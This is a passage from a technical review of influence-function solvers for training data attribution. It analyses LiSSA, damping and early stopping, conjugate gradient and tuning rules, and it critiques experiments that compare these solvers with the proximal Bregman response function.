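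$$u_T = s \sum_{j=0}^{T-1} \big(\mathbf{I} - s(G + \lambda \mathbf{I})\big)^j\, v.$$

Along a principal direction of $G$ with curvature $h$, the series multiplies the query gradient by

$$c_T(h) = \frac{1 - \big(1 - s(h+\lambda)\big)^T}{h + \lambda},$$

while the exact solution multiplies it by $1/(h+\lambda)$. The two agree in the limit if $1 - s(h+\lambda)$ lies between −1 and 1 in every direction. The step size must therefore be below $2/(h+\lambda)$ for the largest curvature. Published conditions usually ask for half of that, which also prevents the recursion from overshooting and swinging back.

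The original recursion has no step size, so it requires every eigenvalue to be at most 1. *HyperINF* (2024), which proposes a different way of inverting the matrix, gives this condition and notes that earlier studies questioned LiSSA's stability in practice. The largest eigenvalues that Klochkov and Liu estimate for real networks range from about 270 to 5,600, so the unscaled recursion would diverge on all of them. If the full Hessian had an eigenvalue below $-\lambda$, the recursion would diverge at any step size, because $Q$ would then have no minimum.

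### Stopping early

Along a direction with curvature $h$, each LiSSA step closes a fraction $s(h+\lambda)$ of the remaining distance to the solution. A few steps are enough in steep directions, where this fraction is large. In flat directions it is tiny, and as long as $s(h+\lambda)T$ is well below 1, the factor $c_T(h)$ is approximately $sT$, so LiSSA scales all these directions by about the same amount.

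Damping produces the same levelling. With damping $\lambda'$, the exact factor is $1/(h+\lambda')$, which is close to $1/\lambda'$ in every direction where $h$ is much smaller than $\lambda'$. Matching the two suggests that LiSSA stopped after $T$ steps behaves like the exact solution with damping

$$\lambda' = \lambda + \frac{1}{sT}.$$

*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) described this effect for truncated series of the same form, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* derives the formula for the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. The formula is an approximation that, for small step sizes, underestimates LiSSA's actual factor by at most 23%, with the largest shortfall where $s(h+\lambda)T$ is about 1.8.

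A small example shows how this affects a ranking. In this example, $G$ has three principal directions, with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, and the query gradient along them is (1, 1, 1). Three training examples have gradients A = (10, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 0.2). A is by far the largest, but it points in the direction in which the rest of the training data constrain the parameters most. The scores below use damping 0.1 and step size 0.009.

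| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product, no curvature | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| LiSSA, 100 steps | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| LiSSA, 2,000 steps | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Exact solution | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.82 |

The gradient product and the exact solution rank the examples in opposite orders. After 100 steps, LiSSA's score for A is right, but its score for C is less than a tenth of the exact value, so it ranks B first. After 2,000 steps the order is correct, though C's score is still 14% too low.

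LiSSA's first step from zero gives $u_1 = s v$, which produces the same ranking as the gradient product. Later steps produce two other rankings before the correct one. The exact solution goes through the same four rankings as its damping decreases.

| Ranking, highest score first | LiSSA steps, at damping 0.1 | Exact solution, at damping |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 to 11 | above 10 |
| B, A, C | 12 to 57 | 2.03 to 10 |
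| B, C, A | 58 to 698 | 0.24 to 2.03 |
| C, B, A | 699 or more | below 0.24 |

The formula for $\lambda'$ places the first two changes almost exactly, but the last at about step 810 instead of 699. At step 100 it gives $\lambda' = 1.2$, twelve times the user's damping of 0.1. An exact method with damping 0.1 would give a different most influential example from this run, even though the two have the same nominal settings and neither contains a programming error.

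Public implementations often start from $u_0 = v$ instead of zero, so the initial scores are the unscaled gradient products. The effect of the starting point fades most slowly in flat directions. Two LiSSA runs that differ only in their starting point can therefore disagree if both stop early.

This probably matters, because the experiments in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* suggest that flat directions contain useful information as well as noise. For small networks trained on handwritten digits and on images of clothing, Wang and colleagues tracked LiSSA's progress separately in groups of directions, from those with eigenvalues above 0.1 to those with eigenvalues above 0.00001. LiSSA converged first in the steep directions. The scores' agreement with retrained networks kept improving long afterwards, as the flat directions converged, and discarding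 the flat directions made it worse. The damping was 0.0001, low enough for these directions to affect the scores. The division into groups is approximate because it used eigenvalues from EK-FAC, as the true ones were infeasible to compute.

### Conjugate gradient

Conjugate gradient minimizes the same quadratic $Q$, but the user has no step size to tune. Each iteration combines the residual $v - (G + \lambda \mathbf{I})u$ with the previous direction to get a new one, then moves to the lowest point of $Q$ along that line. Each direction $p_i$ satisfies $p_i^\top (G + \lambda \mathbf{I})\,p_j = 0$ for every earlier $p_j$, so later moves don't undo earlier ones.

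Without rounding error, conjugate gradient needs at most as many iterations as the matrix has distinct eigenvalues, which is three in the example above. After one iteration, the scores of A, B and C are 0.30, 0.03 and 0.006, which is the same ranking as the gradient product gives. After two, the scores are 0.10, 1.66 and 0.33, and after three they are exact.

B's score after two iterations is almost twice the correct 0.91. Extra damping can't cause this, because it shrinks every factor. Apart from sampling noise, LiSSA can't overshoot either if it starts from zero with a step size below $1/(h+\lambda)$ for the largest curvature. Stopping conjugate gradient early therefore causes a different kind of error, whose size in each direction depends on the query gradient as well as the curvature. This difference alone can make two solvers disagree when both are stopped early.

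Conjugate gradient needs the same matrix at every iteration. If each iteration used a new batch, the matrix would change, the search directions would no longer all be conjugate with respect to the same matrix, and the method would lose the property that makes it fast. It therefore normally processes the whole training set at each iteration.

Fisher and colleagues bound the cost of each method for convex models, counting products of a vector with the Hessian of a single example. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $\kappa$ the condition number (essentially the largest curvature divided by the smallest), $\sigma^2$ the sampling noise and $\varepsilon$ the permitted squared error. Leaving out constants and the less important terms inside the logarithms, the bounds are

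$$\text{conjugate gradient: } n\sqrt{\kappa}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{LiSSA: } \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon} + \kappa \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Conjugate gradient needs more computation as the training set grows, while LiSSA doesn't. But reducing the error a hundredfold takes up to a hundred times as much computation with LiSSA, and only a few more iterations with conjugate gradient. LiSSA is therefore better for a rough estimate on a large dataset, and conjugate gradient for a precise estimate on a small one.

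Fisher and colleagues also compared solvers on two small language models, one fine-tuned to answer factual questions and one to continue passages of text. They used the full Hessian, which had negative eigenvalues in both models, and raised the damping until $Q$ stayed bounded along the path of stochastic gradient descent. With a lot of computation, conjugate gradient and stochastic gradient descent had comparable errors. With a large dataset, stochastic gradient descent gave a reasonable estimate before completing one pass through the data.

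This is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because the reference was an influence estimate from a larger training set. All the solvers' errors therefore include the effect of having less data, which can hide differences between them. On the question-answering task with up to 200 training examples, the smallest error came from a method that keeps only the steepest directions. Discarding flat directions may well make an estimate more stable from one sample to another, but the experiment doesn't test whether it also makes the estimate better at predicting the results of retraining.

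### Step size, batch size and number of steps

LiSSA has a reputation for being hard to tune. When Wang and colleagues tried step sizes in powers of ten, the best one was 1 for handwritten digits, 0.1 for images of clothing and 0.01 for small colour photographs, and the quality of the scores was very sensitive to the choice. Klochkov and Liu argue that no search is necessary, because two properties of $G$ determine all three settings. These are its largest eigenvalue, $h_{\max}$, and its trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues. Their rule is

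$$s = \frac{1}{h_{\max} + \lambda}, \qquad b \ge C\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(G)}{h_{\max}}, \qquad T \text{ of order } \frac{1}{s\lambda},$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $C$ is a constant somewhat above 1.

The step size is the largest that doesn't overshoot in the steepest direction. The flattest direction determines the number of steps, because each step there closes only a fraction $s\lambda$ of the remaining distance. Klochkov and Liu use $T = 2/(s\lambda)$ steps, which, starting from zero, leaves about 14% of the solution in that direction missing. In the previous formula, stopping at this point adds $\lambda/2$ to the damping. The three-example calculation used 2,000 steps, close to the 2,200 that this rule gives.

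The batch-size condition is less obvious, since $\tilde G_t$ equals $G$ on average for any batch size. Suppose a model has 100 parameters and each training example has curvature 100 along one of them, with the examples spread evenly. The average curvature is then 1 in every direction, so the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue is 100. Take a step size of 0.9, a batch of one example and no damping. In any direction, an average of 99 steps out of 100 leave the error unchanged, and the other multiplies it by $1 - 0.9 \times 100 = -89$. The average multiplier is 0.1, so the average over many runs converges quickly. But the average squared error grows by a factor of 80 at every step, so any single run is useless. With a batch of 100, the average squared error instead shrinks by 19% per step.

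A smaller step size would also fix the problem. In this example, a batch size of one converges with a step size of 0.01, though it needs many more steps. Klochkov and Liu construct a logistic regression and prove that LiSSA converges on average on it while its expected squared error goes to infinity.

Their rule for the batch size depends on an assumption about how much curvature varies between batches:

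$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde G_t^2\big] - G^2 \preceq \frac{C}{b}\,\operatorname{tr}(G)\,G,$$

where the sign $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. They derive it for gradients with a particular symmetric distribution and, in language models, for tokens in the same text whose gradients are mostly uncorrelated. They also compared the traces of the two sides in three networks and found that the variation falls with batch size as expected. Comparing traces is a weaker test than checking the inequality in every direction.

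A second test examined convergence. LiSSA ran for 1,000 steps on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with batches of 10, 100 and 200 images. For batches of 10, ten runs were averaged. Even after this averaging, the scores settled faster with 100 or 200 images than with 10.

Klochkov and Liu estimate the trace and the largest eigenvalue of $G$ by multiplying $G$ by random vectors, without forming the matrix itself. The table below gives the resulting settings for damping 5.0 and $C = 2$. The first two networks classify images, and the other three are language models, whose batch sizes are in tokens. Batch sizes and numbers of steps are minimums, and step sizes are maximums.

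| Network | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 100 | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 470 | 0.002 | 5 | 200 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 | 2,000 |

The batch size for ResNet-50 looks like a misprint. The trace they report for this network implies a minimum batch of nearly 90 images, while the other four entries match the rule. For the language models, a sequence of ordinary length contains more tokens than the minimum batch, so one sequence per step is enough.

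LiSSA looks practical with these numbers, and the authors use them to compare it with the PBRF on ImageNet photographs. But the numbers depend heavily on the damping, which Bae and colleagues set to 0.001 for their image classifiers. With that damping, the same rule gives $2/(0.003 \times 0.001)$, or about 670,000 steps per query, for ResNet-18 and 10 million for Mistral. These are worst cases, since directions with curvature well above 0.001 converge much sooner. The number of steps a query needs depends on how much of its gradient, and of the training gradients, lies in the flattest directions.

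Low damping also makes the result noisier. Taking more steps never removes the sampling error, because the step size stays fixed and each new batch disturbs the solution again. In Klochkov and Liu's main theorem, the bound on this error contains a factor of about $1/(2s\lambda)$, which grows as damping falls. Their simplified version omits this factor, so it understates how much noise the theorem allows. Using larger batches or averaging several runs reduces the noise. Running LiSSA twice with different random batches measures the noise directly, but it can't reveal any error from stopping early that both runs share.

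### How damping changes agreement

Raising the damping fixes most of these problems because it reduces the contribution of the flat directions, where early stopping causes the most error. In the three-example calculation, damping of 20 changes the exact scores of A, B and C to 0.083, 0.048 and 0.010. With a step size of 0.008, LiSSA gets within 11% of all three in 13 steps.

The exact ranking is now A, B, C, which matches the order of the gradient products and reverses the exact ranking at damping 0.1. The Pearson correlation between the exact scores and the gradient products has risen from −0.89 to 0.89. The solvers agree with each other and nearly agree with the gradient products, which use no curvature, because heavy damping leaves curvature with little effect on the scores.

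Whether a given damping value is heavy depends on the network. At damping 5.0, curvature affects ResNet-18's scores in very few directions. The eigenvalues of its curvature matrix are never negative and add up to roughly 14,500, so no more than about 3,000 of the 11 million can exceed 5. In nearly all the other directions, the damped inverse is close to what it would be if the loss were flat.

Those few directions can still matter, because gradients are often concentrated in them. For the usual classification losses, $G$ is the average outer product of gradients computed on labels drawn from the network's own predictions, so these gradients are typically large in directions with large eigenvalues. Klochkov and Liu tested the effect with OPT at damping 5.0. They paraphrased ten sentences about history or science and computed the similarity of every pair, both from plain gradients and with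 the inverse curvature included. Unrelated sentences generally had higher similarity under the plain gradients. Including the curvature reduced the weight of the directions that most gradients share, and each sentence's similarity to its paraphrase stood out more clearly.

So damping of 5.0 does not reduce LiSSA to a gradient product in that model. However, the listed step size of 0.003 exceeds the limit of about 0.0013 that the paper's own rule gives for the estimated largest eigenvalue of 780. If both the step size and the eigenvalue were right, the recursion would diverge in the steepest direction.

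Because of this dependence on damping, a high correlation between two solvers is hard to interpret unless both are also compared with the plain gradient product. If both correlate highly with it too, the comparison has hardly tested the inverse. Lowering the damping makes the test more demanding, but each solver must then run long enough that $1/(sT)$, or its counterpart for another method, is small compared with the remaining damping. One can check this by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the ranking changes, but this check can mislead. In the three-example calculation, LiSSA gives the same wrong order at 100, 200 and 400 steps, and the right one at 800.

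## Experiments comparing LiSSA with the proximal Bregman response function

Checking LiSSA properly requires a result from a different procedure, such as the PBRF, which can be computed by ordinary gradient descent. Bae and colleagues compared the two when they introduced the PBRF, using models ranging from logistic regression to a small language model. Klochkov and Liu later did so on ImageNet photographs, and others have extended the comparison to groups of examples and to graph networks.

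### Twenty removals from each network

Bae and colleagues trained each network for $K$ epochs (passes through the training data). They then removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. For each removal, they computed six sets of parameters, one for each procedure in the sequence from cold-start retraining to the LiSSA estimate.

The cold start trained for $1.5K$ epochs from the original random parameters, keeping the original batch order for the first $K$ to limit differences due to chance. The warm start, the penalized warm start, the PBRF and the linearized PBRF each continued from the trained network for $K/2$ epochs. LiSSA used the Gauss-Newton matrix, ran for 5,000 or 10,000 steps and averaged five repeats.

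The simplest models were logistic regressions on two medical datasets. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers, had two hidden layers and either predicted a number or classified images. The larger networks were four convolutional image classifiers, an eight-layer autoencoder that compressed and reconstructed images, and a two-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text. The damping was 0.001 for every model except the transformer, which used 0.01.

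For five networks trained on 6,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, Bae and colleagues correlated LiSSA's predicted changes in test loss with the changes that each procedure produced. The first three columns of numbers are Pearson correlations and the last three are Spearman.

| Network | Pearson, PBRF | Pearson, warm start | Pearson, cold start | Spearman, PBRF | Spearman, warm start | Spearman, cold start |
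|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.98 | 0.22 | −0.55 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 | 0.32 | −0.19 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.51 | −0.16 | 0.99 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 | −0.28 | 0.45 | 0.77 | −0.51 | −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.09 | −0.06 |

The estimates match the PBRF far better than they match either kind of retraining. Smaller differences within the table are less reliable. If each correlation is computed from the 20 removals, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty. The cold-start Pearson values of −0.55 and 0.45 only just exceed that, and the Spearman values for the same two networks are close to zero, so a few extreme removals probably explain them. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.1 to 0.8 for LeNet's correlation of 0.52, and about 0.57 to 0.92 for ResNet-20's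 0.81. The table is therefore not enough evidence that LiSSA works better on VGG13 than on ResNet-20.

The paper repeats the MNIST perceptron results in a second table, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91 against the PBRF instead of 0.99, and a cold-start Pearson correlation of −0.10 instead of −0.55. The other four values are the same. Either one of the tables has misprints or the numbers come from different runs, but the conclusion is the same with both sets of numbers.

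MLPs on three other datasets gave similar results. The Pearson correlations with the PBRF were 0.93 and 0.97 for the two regression tasks and 0.90 for images of clothing, with Spearman correlations between 0.91 and 0.94. No correlation with cold-start retraining exceeded 0.16 in absolute value.

Bae and colleagues then repeated the MLP experiments with the full Hessian in place of the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Spearman correlation with the PBRF fell on all four datasets, with the largest drop, from 0.94 to 0.71, on a dataset about concrete strength. This decline is expected from the derivation of the PBRF, because the curvature of its objective at the trained parameters is the Gauss-Newton matrix.

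They also tried a reference that involves no Bregman divergence, the difference between further training with the example and without it. Wei and colleagues later preferred a similar reference. Its Pearson correlations with influence estimates were between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a plain warm start and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF. (These comparisons appear to use the full-Hessian estimates, because the warm-start and PBRF values are identical to those in the full-Hessian experiment.) So a large part of the mismatch with warm-start retraining comes from the extra training, and subtracting its effect recovers much of the agreement without using an objective designed to suit the method.

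Bae and colleagues also assigned random labels to 10% of the training digits and ranked every example by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled digits, and the influence estimates did about as well. Agreement on this task is a weak test of the solver, though, because a mislabelled digit tends to have a large gradient and would rank highly under many scores.

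### The size of each gap

Correlations compare predictions about test loss. To measure the gaps and errors, Bae and colleagues instead used the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training set. The table shows some of their results. The convolutional networks in it were trained on MNIST.

| Network | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
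|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13 | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
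| ResNet-20 | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The logistic regression result matches the classical theory. In the neural networks, the three gaps together are much larger than the two errors. The same convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had proximity and non-convergence gaps between 2.9 and 6.5 and errors of at most 0.073. Distances cannot be compared between rows, because a network with more outputs, such as an autoencoder that reconstructs 784 pixels, can have a larger distance for that reason alone.

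The gaps also help to explain the warm-start correlations. Only the proximity and non-convergence gaps separate a warm start from the PBRF, and the Spearman correlation between LiSSA and the warm start tends to fall as their sum grows. The sum is 0.12 for AlexNet (correlation 0.58), 0.22 for the MNIST perceptron (0.35), about 9 for both LeNet (0.25) and ResNet-20 (0.09), and 13.5 for VGG13 (−0.51). Five networks are too few to prove a relationship, but the pattern fits the idea that retraining departs from the estimates because it measures a different quantity.

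Small errors in this table do not guarantee accurate scores. AlexNet has the largest solver error of the four convolutional networks but the best correlation with the PBRF, while LeNet has one of the smallest errors and the worst Spearman correlation. This is probably because the table shows errors relative to the gaps, whereas a score's accuracy depends on the error relative to the effect of removing the example. Removing one of 6,000 digits may change the outputs very little. If the PBRF changed them by 0.002 on average, a solver error of 0.002 would be as large as the effect, but still two thousand times smaller than ResNet-20's proximity gap.

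The errors are negligible for every network except the transformer. Its linearization and solver errors add up to 8.3, about 5% of the sum of the five differences, and its linearization error is thousands of times larger than any other network's. Bae and colleagues report no correlations for the transformer, their only language model, though correlations are the evidence they give for the image classifiers.

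### What makes the gaps larger or smaller

Using the MNIST perceptron, Bae and colleagues changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Range | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | 16 to 8,192 units | linearization error falls |
| More layers | 1 to 15 | no strong effect |
| Longer training | 100 to 9,000 epochs | non-convergence gap falls |
| Stronger weight decay | 0.00001 to 0.5 | all five differences fall |
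| Stronger damping | 0.000001 to 0.5 | both errors fall, proximity gap grows |
| More examples removed | groups of increasing size | linearization error grows sharply, warm-start gap grows |

Width has this effect because wider networks behave more like linear functions of their parameters, and the formula relies on that linearity. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, makes the training loss more like a convex function with a single minimum, so the neural network becomes more like the logistic regression in the first row of the previous table.

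The result for depth conflicts with that of Basu, Pope and Feizi, who reported in 2020 that influence functions become less accurate as networks get deeper and wider. They judged accuracy by retraining, so their measure combined all five differences. Bae and colleagues measured each difference separately and found none strongly related to depth. But they tested only one type of network on a small, easy dataset, and neither finding establishes what happens in a deep transformer.

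Damping matters most when interpreting the correlations between LiSSA and the PBRF. Stronger damping makes the two agree better but moves the PBRF further from the result of retraining, so a higher correlation can accompany a worse estimate of that result.

### ImageNet photographs

Klochkov and Liu tested whether LiSSA converges with the settings from their rule. They used the image classifiers ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and randomly chose 25 training images and 500 test images from ImageNet. For each training image, they ran LiSSA once and calculated 500 influence scores. They then fine-tuned the network on the PBRF objective for the same image and recorded the change on each test image. The settings assume damping of 5.0, which is 5,000 times the value that Bae and colleagues used for image classifiers.

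Plots of the LiSSA scores against the PBRF scores fell into three classes. For some training images, the points lay along the diagonal, so LiSSA approximated the PBRF. For others, both sets of scores were hard to distinguish from zero. For the rest, both sets were large but did not match. Klochkov and Liu do not report correlations or the number of images in each class, so the comparison has no overall measure of agreement.

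Images in the second class provide little evidence either way. Both methods indicate that each image has little effect on these 500 predictions, which is probably true of most ImageNet photographs, but any method that returned small numbers would give the same result.

Klochkov and Liu suggest that in the third class, fine-tuning moved the network too far for the quadratic approximation to hold. That would be linearization error, and it would excuse the solver. The explanation is hard to reconcile with the amount of reweighting. They changed the weight of the training image by $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, while removing one of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images would require a change of about $8 \times 10^{-7}$, nearly 80 times as much. In the quadratic approximation the parameters move by

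$$\lVert \delta \rVert = \epsilon\,\big\lVert (G + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1} g \big\rVert \le \frac{\epsilon}{\lambda}\,\lVert g \rVert,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the training image's loss. With $\lambda = 5$, the bound is $2 \times 10^{-9}$ times the length of the gradient. Even a gradient of length 1,000 would move the whole vector of 11 million parameters by no more than two millionths. A network should be very close to linear over such a distance, unless the fine-tuning itself became unstable.

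The approximation is more likely to fail in LiSSA. LiSSA multiplies the Gauss-Newton matrix by its current vector $u$, which requires the derivative of the network's outputs in the direction $u$. Klochkov and Liu estimate this derivative by finite differences, running the network at $\theta + 0.01u$ and $\theta - 0.01u$. The PBRF run ends about $10^{-8}u$ from where it started, so if both methods find the same $u$, LiSSA evaluates the network at points about a million times further away than the PBRF run reaches. When the gradient is large, $u$ is large too, and the finite difference may then be a poor estimate of the derivative.

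Sampling is another possible cause. If Klochkov and Liu used the batch size of 5 listed for ResNet-50, it was far below the minimum of nearly 90 that their rule implies, and individual runs may have been unstable. For one training image, LiSSA on ResNet-50 overflowed, producing numbers too large for the computer to store. They attribute this to a large gradient, but the exact recursion is linear in the gradient, so a gradient ten times larger only makes the result ten times larger. Overflow suggests that the recursion was growing from step to step, or that the finite differences had become inaccurate.

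Three checks that need little compute could distinguish these explanations. If halving $\epsilon$ halves the PBRF change, the fine-tuning has stayed in the linear range. If shrinking the 0.01 used in the finite differences changes LiSSA's scores, the cause is finite-difference error. If rerunning LiSSA with new batches changes its scores, the cause is sampling noise.

### Why matched runs agree before they converge

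Klochkov and Liu used the same step size, batch size and number of steps for the PBRF as for LiSSA, which is itself a form of stochastic gradient descent. This weakens what looks like the best evidence for LiSSA, the images whose scores lie on the diagonal.

To see the consequence, suppose that the network stays close enough to its trained parameters for the PBRF objective to be quadratic. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in the parameters after $t$ steps of fine-tuning, and $\tilde G_t$ the Gauss-Newton matrix of the batch at step $t$. With the sign convention used for removal, the PBRF run follows

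$$\delta_t = \delta_{t-1} - s\big[(\tilde G_t + \lambda \mathbf{I})\,\delta_{t-1} - \epsilon g\big].$$

LiSSA, applied to the same gradient $g$, follows

$$u_t = u_{t-1} - s\big[(\tilde G_t + \lambda \mathbf{I})\,u_{t-1} - g\big].$$

Start both at zero and give both the same batches. If $\delta_{t-1} = \epsilon u_{t-1}$, substituting this into the first equation gives

$$\delta_t = \epsilon\Big(u_{t-1} - s\big[(\tilde G_t + \lambda \mathbf{I})\,u_{t-1} - g\big]\Big) = \epsilon u_t.$$

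Since the relation holds at the start, it holds at every step. The two runs are the same computation up to the factor $\epsilon$, so dividing the PBRF changes by $\epsilon$ puts their scores exactly on the diagonal.

This is true after a thousand steps and after one step, when both runs have computed only $s g$ and the scores are products of gradients with no curvature information. It would be true even if the runs diverged. With different batches, the individual runs differ, but their averages still follow the same path.

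The three-example calculation from the discussion of LiSSA shows how misleading the agreement can be. After 100 steps with damping 0.1, LiSSA's scores for A, B and C were 0.10, 0.57 and 0.17, while the exact scores were 0.10, 0.91 and 1.82. Matched PBRF runs of 100 steps, one for each example, would reproduce LiSSA's scores. The correlation between LiSSA and the PBRF would then be 1, even though the correlation between LiSSA's scores and the exact ones is only 0.11.

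A matched comparison can still expose a programming mistake, inaccurate finite differences, excessive sampling noise or a nonlinear network, but it can't test whether either run has converged, which is what Klochkov and Liu set out to confirm. Their eigenvalue estimates and convergence proof offer some reassurance about convergence that the plots don't. With damping of 5.0 and large enough batches, the listed settings should complete about 90% of the solution in the flattest directions for ResNet-18 and 87% for ResNet-50.

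To test convergence, one could run the PBRF optimization until the gradient of its objective is close to zero, preferably with a different optimizer. One could also test LiSSA without the PBRF by multiplying its output by $G + \lambda \mathbf{I}$, computed on a large sample of data, and checking whether the result is close to $g$.

Bae and colleagues did not match their runs in this way. They used separate step sizes and different numbers of steps for LiSSA and the PBRF, which makes their correlations more informative. But both methods started from zero displacement and may have stopped early. LiSSA's scaling settings correspond to step sizes between 0.002 and 0.1. With damping of 0.001 and 5,000 or 10,000 steps, LiSSA would have completed between 1% and 63% of the solution in the flattest directions. To compute the PBRF, they fine-tuned for half the original epochs, which is about 23,400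 steps for the MNIST perceptron. The learning rates they searched would complete between 0.2% and 90% of the solution in those directions.

Two runs that stop before fully converging can agree well even when their lengths differ, because both have converged in steep directions and, in very flat ones, both have only rescaled the gradient, though by different amounts. The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 therefore show that the two procedures agree, but not that either has reached the exact solution for a damping of 0.001.

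The argument also applies to the linearization errors of 0.000. Bae and colleagues computed both the PBRF and its linearized version by gradient descent from the same starting point, for the same number of epochs. Near that point the two objectives have almost the same gradient, so the two runs stay close at first. If the runs stopped before reaching their minima, the measured linearization error is smaller than the error at the minima.

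### Groups of examples and edited graphs

Choi and colleagues tested larger removals and measured scale as well as rank. They used a logistic regression that distinguishes dogs from fish, an MNIST perceptron and ResNet9, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For each removal ratio they drew 100 random groups of training examples, optimized the PBRF once per group and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 100 test examples. Their measure of accuracy, besides the Spearman correlation, was

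$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the predicted change for group $i$ and $b_i$ the change under the PBRF. Unlike a correlation, it falls when the predictions are uniformly too large or too small.

The simplest version of their correction restores the curvature of the removed examples, but it can only rescale the sum of the individual scores. It improved $R^2$ over the plain sum in all three models. The median $R^2$ was 0.891 for the logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, 0.993 for the perceptron with 10% removed and 0.965 for ResNet9 with 1% removed. Choi and colleagues then split each group into two clusters and weighted their contributions separately, which raised the medians to 0.945, 0.995 and 0.975. The split closed half of the remaining gap to an $R^2$ of 1 in the logistic regression, but less than a third of it in ResNet9.

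Among groups of the same size, the plain sum tended to have larger errors when the members' scores for a given test example varied more. Scores can vary widely even when their total is close to zero. In one group of MNIST digits, for example, the two clusters had opposite effects on several classes. So a group with a small predicted effect can still have influential members, and the prediction may be among the less reliable ones.

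A different extension concerns networks whose training data form a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, estimate what would happen if one link were deleted or added. They cannot use the original PBRF, because changing a link alters the inputs of many examples at once. Their version minimizes

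$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[L_i^{\text{edited}}(\theta) - L_i^{\text{original}}(\theta)\big],$$

where $D_i$ is the Bregman term for predictions on the original graph. Only the last sum is new. It rewards parameters that predict well on the edited graph and badly on the original one.

Heo and colleagues ran LiSSA for up to 10,000 steps and compared its predictions with the results of fine-tuning on this objective. They predicted validation loss, a measure of how much information travels between distant nodes, and a measure of how much neighbouring nodes differ. Correlations reached 0.95 for a four-layer network on the Cora citation graph, and were above 0.8 for other graphs and two other types of network, each with two layers. When they inserted 100 links at once, the correlation for validation loss was 0.84, though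 accuracy declined as the number of insertions grew.

These figures are weaker evidence about LiSSA than they appear. Editing a link changes the trained parameters, but it also changes how information flows through the network when the parameters stay fixed. Heo and colleagues predict the second effect with an ordinary derivative that involves no inverse matrix. The two effects were similar in size and only weakly correlated, so predicting the second well would produce a substantial overall correlation even if LiSSA predicted the first poorly. Correlating LiSSA's predictions with the effect of the parameter change alone would be a cleaner test.

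The comparison with an earlier method is also difficult to interpret. The earlier method's correlations were only 0.09 and 0.14 for the two measures of information flow, but Heo and colleagues compared it with retraining on the edited graph and compared their own method with the PBRF. Some of the improvement from 0.09 to 0.95 may therefore come from the easier target. The earlier method also omits the direct effect of the edited link.

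### How large the tested networks are

ResNet-50, with 25 million parameters, is the largest network in these comparisons, and its results are the hardest to interpret. The graph networks had hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. Bae and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with 256 dimensions per layer and measured only its gaps. Klochkov and Liu ran LiSSA on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, but they compared the result with plain gradient similarity, not with the PBRF.

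Compute and numerical precision are both obstacles to larger tests. Every removed example needs its own fine-tuning run. In a training set of a billion sequences, removing one changes its weight by $10^{-9}$, and the resulting change in loss may be too small for single-precision numbers, which hold about seven digits. Klochkov and Liu already used double precision for a weight of $10^{-8}$. Increasing the weight makes the effect measurable, but moves the change further from the infinitesimal one that the formula describes. Grosse and colleagues did apply the PBRF to language models, mainly to find out whether EK-FAC, which needs much less compute, could replace LiSSA.

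## Kronecker-factored curvature: how it works and what each simplification costs

LiSSA and conjugate gradient use the true Gauss-Newton matrix but solve the linear system only approximately. EK-FAC replaces the matrix with a simpler one and solves the new system exactly, so running it for longer doesn't make it more accurate. Three simplifications lead from the Hessian to K-FAC, and EK-FAC partly corrects the last of them.

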